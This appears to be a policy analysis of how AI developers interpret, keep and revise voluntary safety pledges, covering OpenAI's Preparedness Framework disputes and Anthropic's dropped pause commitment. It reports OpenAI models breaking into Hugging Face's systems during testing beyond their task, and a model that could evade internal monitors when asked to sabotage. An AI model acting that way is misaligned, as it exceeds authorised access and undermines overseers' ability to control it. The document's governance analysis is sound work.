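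In December 2025 the government signed a three-year agreement with Google DeepMind. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not define "priority" or require access before release, so Google could again release a model before giving the institute access, as it did in March 2025, without clearly breaking the agreement.

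Another parliamentary question the following month was whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The British government helped to write a promise that companies would explain how governments take part in their testing, yet it will not supply the same information itself. Its refusal makes Google's silence in April 2025 a little easier to understand, although the information cannot have been very sensitive, since Google did answer in August.

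### What Google changed

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, as a "preview" on 18 November 2025. This time it linked to a model card in the launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google also said in the announcement that the UK institute had received early access, and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. It held back a more powerful mode, Deep Think, to give safety testers more time with it.

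Google writes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it tests for severe dangers at the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Outside groups tested a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and their findings informed Google's judgement that the model had not reached any danger threshold. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main outside programme tested a version that came out after the public release.

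Google's change partly meets the letter's three demands. Google treated a preview as a release that needed a card, which largely satisfies the first demand. It published one report promptly, but the lawmakers wanted a timeline for all future models. The announcement names some testers, but the safety report refers only to "third party evaluator(s)" and does not say when they did their work.

Google still relies on one model's tests to clear another. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the results for Gemini 3 Pro to conclude that the smaller Flash model is unlikely to reach a danger threshold. This is much safer than using Gemini 2.0's tests to clear the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Google may have done in March 2025, because Flash is less capable than the model Google tested.

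PauseAI UK suggests that its campaign had some effect. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's review of its own work, notes that the institute got Gemini 3 Pro before release "a couple of months after the letter was published". It also reports that several members of Parliament who signed the letter later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that the group helped organise, and that the letter helped establish the group's voice in British AI policy.

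The timing suggests that the campaign may have prompted the early access, but there are other explanations. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, so it may have returned to its usual practice, and new legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were already pushing companies to document their tests. There is stronger evidence that the campaign prompted the August disclosure, because Google had left the question about government testing unanswered since April and answered it when TIME was about to publish the letter.

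## Disputes over OpenAI's danger thresholds

Google's critics had to argue from a few loosely worded paragraphs that many companies shared, but a company's own safety framework can be far more specific. OpenAI's is 21 pages long and placed a close second among the twelve Stelling and colleagues graded. In 2026 critics twice accused OpenAI of ignoring the framework, and both disputes depended on a few words.

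### What High and Critical mean

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is rated High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented new one.

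For cybersecurity, the two levels work like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws | Secure the model; guard against misuse before releasing it; guard against misalignment when using it in-house on a large scale; contribute to better cyberdefence |
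| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or getting round their controls.

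The promise to halt is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI has to stop only until it has "specified" the standards. It also promises in the framework to have sufficient safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model. But OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it, so a halt might last only as long as it takes to draft a document. In April 2025, OpenAI listed security practices for High models but set no standard for Critical ones.

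OpenAI also decides which level a model has reached. Its staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. The group weighs the results with other evidence, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The same person appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review these decisions and the full board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

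### A study that found no guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined how much the document requires of these decision-makers. They used affordance theory, which deals with how an object's design makes an action easier or harder. In the theory's terms, a seat-belt alarm requests that a driver buckle up, while a car that will not start with the belt undone demands it. Coggins and colleagues sorted OpenAI's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action.

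Under one provision, OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" (the SAG is the Safety Advisory Group). The researchers concluded that this allows the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations. Under another, the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. They classed this as only a request that the board step in, since the board could choose not to. They also found that OpenAI requests tests for just three of the 24 categories of AI risk in a database compiled at MIT. They found no demands for action anywhere in the framework and concluded that it does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

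However, Coggins and colleagues reserve the word "demand" for something nobody can work around, and they stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary document could demand anything. Even if OpenAI amended the framework to give its safety staff a veto over releases, it would only be requesting that the chief executive respect the veto. The main conclusion therefore follows from the definition and would apply to any company's framework, however firmly worded.

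Some of their classifications are also doubtful. They conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous abilities, based on a note that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its work. "Allows" would be fairer than "encourages". Their tables also omit the promise to halt development, which is the firmest in the document.

The study is more useful for showing who could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model than for judging whether OpenAI has broken its commitments, because it gives readers no way to tell what each provision requires. The Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release, and the board can but does not have to.

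### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High ability but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

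The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI risked fines because a new California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", or indirect tests, and that the company's own experts agreed.

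The disputed line in the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", described in an appendix, for "large-scale internal deployment". The line does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of OpenAI's table, but in the column that describes the risk. OpenAI warns there that a model combining long-range autonomy with the ability to bypass technical controls could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk.

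OpenAI's reading has some support. The risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and if the danger arises only when a model can act alone for a long time, a less autonomous model may not need them. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in any model with High abilities. That entry would be partly redundant if every model with High cyber ability needed the safeguards anyway. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog by a writer with no stake in the dispute, read the line as the critics later did but qualified that reading with "probably".

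The critics have the better reading, though, mainly because of the appendix that the line cites. In that appendix, OpenAI lists several ways to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. One is a "lack of autonomous capability", supported by tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way OpenAI fears. OpenAI would hardly need to list this if models without autonomy were already exempt. So the requirement most naturally covers every model with High cyber ability that OpenAI uses widely in-house, and OpenAI can meet it by proving that the model lacks autonomy.

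This affects the burden of proof. If models without autonomy are exempt, OpenAI need only say that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" autonomy. If lack of autonomy is instead a way of meeting the requirement, OpenAI has to show that the model cannot act autonomously, and it admitted that it had no definitive test for this.

OpenAI's evidence was mixed. In the system card, it wrote that the results of the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, noted that the model's growing abilities might weaken safety arguments that rely on what a model cannot do. But those tests used short tasks, and the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company.

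OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. A model can be rated High in cybersecurity if it can automate an operation from start to finish, and OpenAI had just written that it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. It is hard to see how it could then be confident that the model lacked the autonomy to do the same thing. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for caution when classifying the model, but not when deciding which safeguards it needed.

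The accusation has a weakness too, because the line applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, not to public release, and OpenAI never defined "large-scale". To prove a breach, critics would have to show how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. His point about updating the plan holds even if the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card released with the model, so outsiders learned of the extra condition only when the company was already relying on it.

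### Did a break-in meet the Critical threshold?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that several safety experts argued the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. If so, OpenAI had to halt the models' development until it had specified Critical safeguards. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. When Fortune put that question to the company, it did not answer, but promised a technical report once it had reviewed the incident.

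Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading. He also saw that OpenAI might disagree, because the threshold mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were serious enough. OpenAI could, for example, insist on seeing a model take deep control of an operating system. The threshold's wording is also odd, because read literally it would exclude a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws.

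But that doubt affects only one of the two ways to reach Critical. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, regardless of how severe the attack is. The break-in was not part of the task OpenAI had set, so critics could say that the models had even less direction than the threshold allows. OpenAI could still reply that the strategy was not "novel" or that the target was not "hardened", since it defined neither word.

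In August OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It did not give a level for the unreleased model, but in September it designated a different model as Critical and called it the first, so it had not classed either of the July models as Critical. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement why the unreleased model fell short. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had told Fortune that if the July incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

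The break-in also reopened the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that a model which had reportedly operated alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading the safeguards against misalignment were now required. OpenAI did have some safeguards. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its largest training runs, but had not monitored every run with tool use. It also believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the models had weaker protection during the test. That was a serious gap, but perhaps not a breach, because a test is not obviously a "large-scale internal deployment".

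### OpenAI applies the threshold to Astra

On 7 August, two weeks after those criticisms, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in the model. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

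On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. In expert tests against a well-defended browser and operating system, the model had found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within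 days. Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

These decisions are the best evidence that a loose threshold can influence the company that wrote it. OpenAI could have used the phrase "of all severity levels" to keep Astra at High, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it. It chose the stricter label and accepted some drawbacks. By its own estimate, monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work. OpenAI also published unflattering results in its *Safety overview* (2026), which reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked the model to carry out sabotage.

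Still, OpenAI had promised to halt development but carried out only a partial pause, with some training and testing of Astra continuing under stricter controls. OpenAI can reply that it only suspected the model was Critical until 1 September, and that it had set the new safety requirements by then. But in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. The halt would have started on 7 August if OpenAI had applied the same caution to Astra.

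The order of events weakens the case further. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it designated Astra as Critical, so the designation itself did not stop anything. The two-week pause may not have been a response to the threshold either. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes the pause as following the July break-in, and it may have begun before anyone at the company suspected that Astra was Critical. The 18 August announcement gives both events as reasons. A company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would probably have tightened its security even without a framework.

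The standard Astra's safeguards had to meet is also unclear. OpenAI said they must stop malicious users from attacking well-defended systems with the model, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether 85% would have delayed the release or why 91.5% was enough for a Critical model.

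The threshold affected what OpenAI disclosed about Astra, and it probably contributed to the delay. But to show that it binds the company, we would need a case in which OpenAI wanted to go ahead and the framework delayed it for longer than its own staff thought necessary. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, and it decided at every step how long to wait.

### The unfinished rewrite

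In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It then designated Astra as Critical under that same version. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and not made a promise, but it meant that OpenAI had to work out its Critical safeguards while already developing a model that needed them.

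In August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

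By late September OpenAI had published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it described its current methods, from training to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. But it appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, three months after releasing Astra, so the April 2025 text, including both disputed phrases, seems to still be in force.

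Rewriting the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might not remove the current wording everywhere. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It repeats the threshold almost word for word under the name "Tier 3", including "of all severity levels". Its section on safety measures rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not repeat the promise to halt development. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the "foundation" of its approach. If the company changes the threshold in one document, it will have to change the other or work with two definitions.

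Better drafting could settle most of the 2026 disputes. OpenAI could add the autonomy condition to its list of requirements or drop it, define "large-scale", and specify which kinds of flaw, in how many systems, make a model Critical. Setting a pass mark for the safeguards is more important but would be harder, because test results vary with the testers' skill. In its 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a standard, OpenAI could classify every model correctly and still release a Critical one whenever its leaders felt confident enough in the safeguards.

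## How companies revise or withdraw their pledges

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, and critics have since argued about whether a company can revise such a promise without breaking it.

### What the Seoul terms allow

Under the Seoul commitments, a company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company publishes the changes and its reasons. The company does not have to give advance notice, consult anyone or show that the new version is as safe as the old one. Nobody is assigned to judge those reasons, so the company could simply say that it was unable to meet the old standard.

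The Seoul rule that companies must publish their reasons for dropping a promise is still useful. Critics can dispute the reasons a company gives, and if it deletes a promise without comment, they can prove that it broke the Seoul terms by comparing the old and new documents.

It is less clear whether any promise is exempt from revision. Even if the clause covers only a company's methods, and not its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, the company still sets the threshold for what counts as too dangerous. It could leave the wording of the promise unchanged and raise the threshold until the promise no longer applied to any model it wanted to build.

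### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

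In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its limits, but only in consultation with governments.

After three revisions, the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It added that the policy helped satisfy the company's White House and Seoul commitments.

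Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and divides safeguards into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second covers more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

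The table compares what Anthropic promised to do if it had such a model and lacked adequate safeguards for it.

| Situation | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
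| At least one close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |
| A rogue state is about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its limits, in consultation with governments | No promise to delay |

The third situation is probably the most likely, since it takes only one careless competitor. Anthropic's promises also tend not to apply when the evidence is uncertain, because neither takes effect without "clear evidence" of Anthropic's own lead or "strong evidence" of its rivals' safeguards. A model that could help design new biological weapons, but could not greatly speed up research, would trigger neither promise. For that kind of model, Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones.

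Anthropic added some duties in exchange. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. The public would probably find out that Anthropic was going ahead with a dangerous model, and why, but under the old policy Anthropic had promised not to go ahead.

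After readers asked about the new wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other situations too. By July, it had written in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those situations. Every company is already free to pause, so this sentence commits Anthropic to little more than considering a pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

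In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

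The first reason explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it does little to justify dropping a pause. Anthropic says it had already been applying the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The third reason is much stronger, because if nobody can meet a standard, a promise to pause until the company meets it could become a promise to stop permanently.

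Anthropic also pointed out that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. This is its best defence, because a company that keeps the word "pause" and quietly lowers the standard will usually attract less criticism than one that admits it may not pause. Anthropic admitted this before it was forced to choose whether to pause.

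Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The second remark somewhat supports the critics' case, since Odysseus asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted later.

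Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In a second post, Mowshowitz argued that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise describes the original pause as a commitment by Anthropic, not merely a plan.

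Anthropic can point out that its 2023 policy allowed the board to make changes and stated that the framework would evolve. But in the same policy, Anthropic said it expected mostly incremental updates, and it mentioned substantial loosening only for emergencies. Its changelog describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite". Anthropic seems to have followed its procedure for changes, but anyone who took a job there because of the promise to pause has a fair complaint.

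The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, accuses Anthropic of courting investors and the public with "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers specifically cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause.

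The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Verdon presumably does not want Anthropic to pause, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic's image than of agreement that it should restore the promise. "Quietly" is also the wrong word for the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long public explanation, though it better describes some of the company's smaller edits.

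### Other companies' promises to pause

The reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute made this a key finding, but it attributes the specific charges against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one of the seven reviewers. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The changes included in the finding are rather different from one another.

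OpenAI's April 2025 framework keeps its promise to halt development at the Critical level but weakens it with a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reviewer objected that this clause leaves room to adjust requirements according to what competitors do.

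The reviewer said that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the institute recommended that the company reverse the change. The version Google published for the Paris summit had already made its safeguards depend on what other developers did, so little of the promise was unconditional.

The charge that Meta also weakened its commitment to pausing is the least specific. Meta's earlier threshold already depended on rivals, since it covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a disaster. The same reviewers praised Meta for adding detail to its framework, so a company can publish a more detailed document while promising less.

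Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further than the finding in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy allows something close to this, provided the company argues that the benefits justify the risks, but allowing such a release doesn't mean the company plans one.

### Does it help if only one company stops?

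Anthropic's main argument for making its pledges depend on what rivals do is that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry.

This argument is strongest for misuse of models that anyone can buy or download, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model. If a rival has already released one, Anthropic does little good by withholding an equally capable model and may deprive people of something useful.

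The argument that one company's pause could make things worse is weaker for accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because each developer adds a separate risk. If three companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. If one company stops, that chance falls to about 4%. The pause would make things worse only if it led the other two to take more risks, raising each one's chance to about 3% or more. That could happen, but Anthropic would need evidence for it. The company nevertheless applies the argument to its "highly capable" models, for which it lists loss of control as one of the main dangers.

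Critics also reply that a promise conditional on rivals stops applying when it is most needed. A company will be most tempted to cut corners in a close race against careless competitors, which is also when Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies. The Future of Life Institute warned in its report on the Index that such conditions encourage a collective race to the bottom. In 2023 Anthropic had said that it wrote its footnote about other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom".

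OpenAI's clause is better protected against this, because the company has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and admit what it is doing. But the least careful developer still influences how far OpenAI may weaken its safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the clause's conditions have been met.

Conditional promises could still be useful if they helped companies stop together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these calls were conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.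 If every company waits for proof that the others will stop, they may all continue even though each would prefer a general pause.

Anthropic's 2026 policy goes slightly further than those calls because it promises a delay if all the company's close rivals can show that their models are safe, but Anthropic itself judges the evidence. The promise would be stronger if an independent body could confirm that the rivals had met the condition, because Anthropic could no longer avoid a delay by saying it was unsure.

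### Small edits and new readings

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with a log of changes, and for some versions it supplies a marked-up copy showing each edit. Anthropic (2026) also reports its own lapses in that log. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic was open about the lapse and gave a sensible reason for the extension, that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, even if a suspicious reader might say that it missed a deadline and then moved it.

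Other changes are easier to miss. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it activated its third-level safeguards. The policy's changelog mentions the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's website describes "minor updates" and lists a new, more general promise to reconsider thresholds, without mentioning the promise it replaced.

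In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its third-level security had to keep out. The footnote had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to bypass its safeguards than to steal it. This may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated those safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no outside body could object to the revision or demand a justification.

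A company can also change what a promise covers by redefining one of its terms. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Both decisions probably make the threshold harder to reach. Only a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", so the decisions also affect when Anthropic has to delay a model or submit its risk report to outside review.

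Anthropic at least published these definitions with its reasons. OpenAI's narrow reading of the safeguards benefited GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company disclosed that reading only in the model's system card.

Outsiders can catch many of these changes by keeping dated copies of each policy and comparing them. METR lists successive versions of several companies' frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues compared versions and found that xAI had changed "would" to "may". Dated copies can also reveal suspicious timing, as with Anthropic's two edits in the spring of 2025.

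Comparing two versions of a policy cannot reveal whether a company now interprets unchanged wording differently, or whether staff have stopped following a clause. It also helps little when a policy has been completely rewritten. Anthropic did not supply a marked-up copy of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers have to work out for themselves which old promises are missing. For example, the 2023 promise to keep its finances ready for a pause has no counterpart in the 2026 text.

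### The White House commitments after January 2025

The White House commitments faded without being revised. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration revoked federal AI safety requirements that Biden had introduced, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. It does not appear to have formally cancelled the commitments, and could hardly have done so, since the companies had made them. But no federal official seems to have pressed the companies to keep them.

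The commitments probably still stand formally. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and in February 2026 Anthropic was still complaining that safety proposals had made little progress at the federal level. A company might argue that newer state or European rules count as those regulations, at least for public reporting.

In March 2025, Anthropic still cited the White House commitments, linking to an archived copy of Biden's White House website. Version 3.0 of its policy, published eleven months later, mentions neither those commitments nor the Seoul ones. The omission does not prove that Anthropic has abandoned them, but readers can no longer tell from the policy whether the company thinks it is keeping them.

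In September 2026 six companies signed the new one-page accord with the Trump White House. Five of them were among the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. The other eleven, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, did not sign the new accord, and outsiders may have to ask them whether they still consider the 2023 commitments binding.

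## What vague wording costs public pressure

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no set penalty, so its critics depend mostly on public pressure. That pressure works only if somebody notices the breach, an audience of customers, staff, investors or politicians agrees that it is one, and the company loses something as a result. Vague wording weakens the pressure mainly by making it harder for the audience to agree that a breach occurred.

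### A simple model of pressure

Suppose a company cares only about what a pledge costs it. It will keep the pledge if:

cost of keeping it < chance of notice × chance of agreement × loss

Suppose a pledge costs a company 10 units to keep, and the company would lose 100 if the public decided it had broken its word. There is a 50% chance that anyone notices a breach. If the wording is clear enough to give a 90% chance that the public agrees the pledge was broken, the expected loss from breaking it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. That is more than the 10 units it costs to keep the pledge, so the company keeps it. If the wording is so loose that the chance of agreement is only 15%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.15 × 100 = 7.5, and the company loses less by breaking the pledge.

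The break-even point in this example is a 20% chance of agreement. Critics could try to make up for loose wording by watching the company more closely, but at 15% agreement they would have to raise the chance of notice from 50% to about 67% to break even. At 5% agreement, even a 100% chance of notice would not be enough.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the model omits a lot. Staff who believe in a promise may keep it at a loss, or resign when their managers break it. Breaking a promise can create legal risk, and some promises pay for themselves, for instance when testing catches a fault that would have driven customers away. The three factors also affect one another. A journalist has less reason to look for a breach that nobody could prove, so vague wording probably also makes a breach less likely to be noticed.

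The model also assumes that a company loses nothing if it keeps its pledge. But if the wording is vague, critics may accuse that company too. If it loses an average of 3 units to unfair accusations, then breaking the pledge, with an expected loss of 7.5 units, is only 4.5 units worse than keeping it.

### Who bears the cost

Vague wording affects campaigners first, because they have to explain what a promise means before they can accuse anyone of breaking it. PauseAI published a briefing on the Seoul paragraphs alongside the lawmakers' letter to Google, but few members of the public will read an argument about the difference between "should" and "will". Interpretation also takes time that a small group could spend finding breaches or recruiting supporters.

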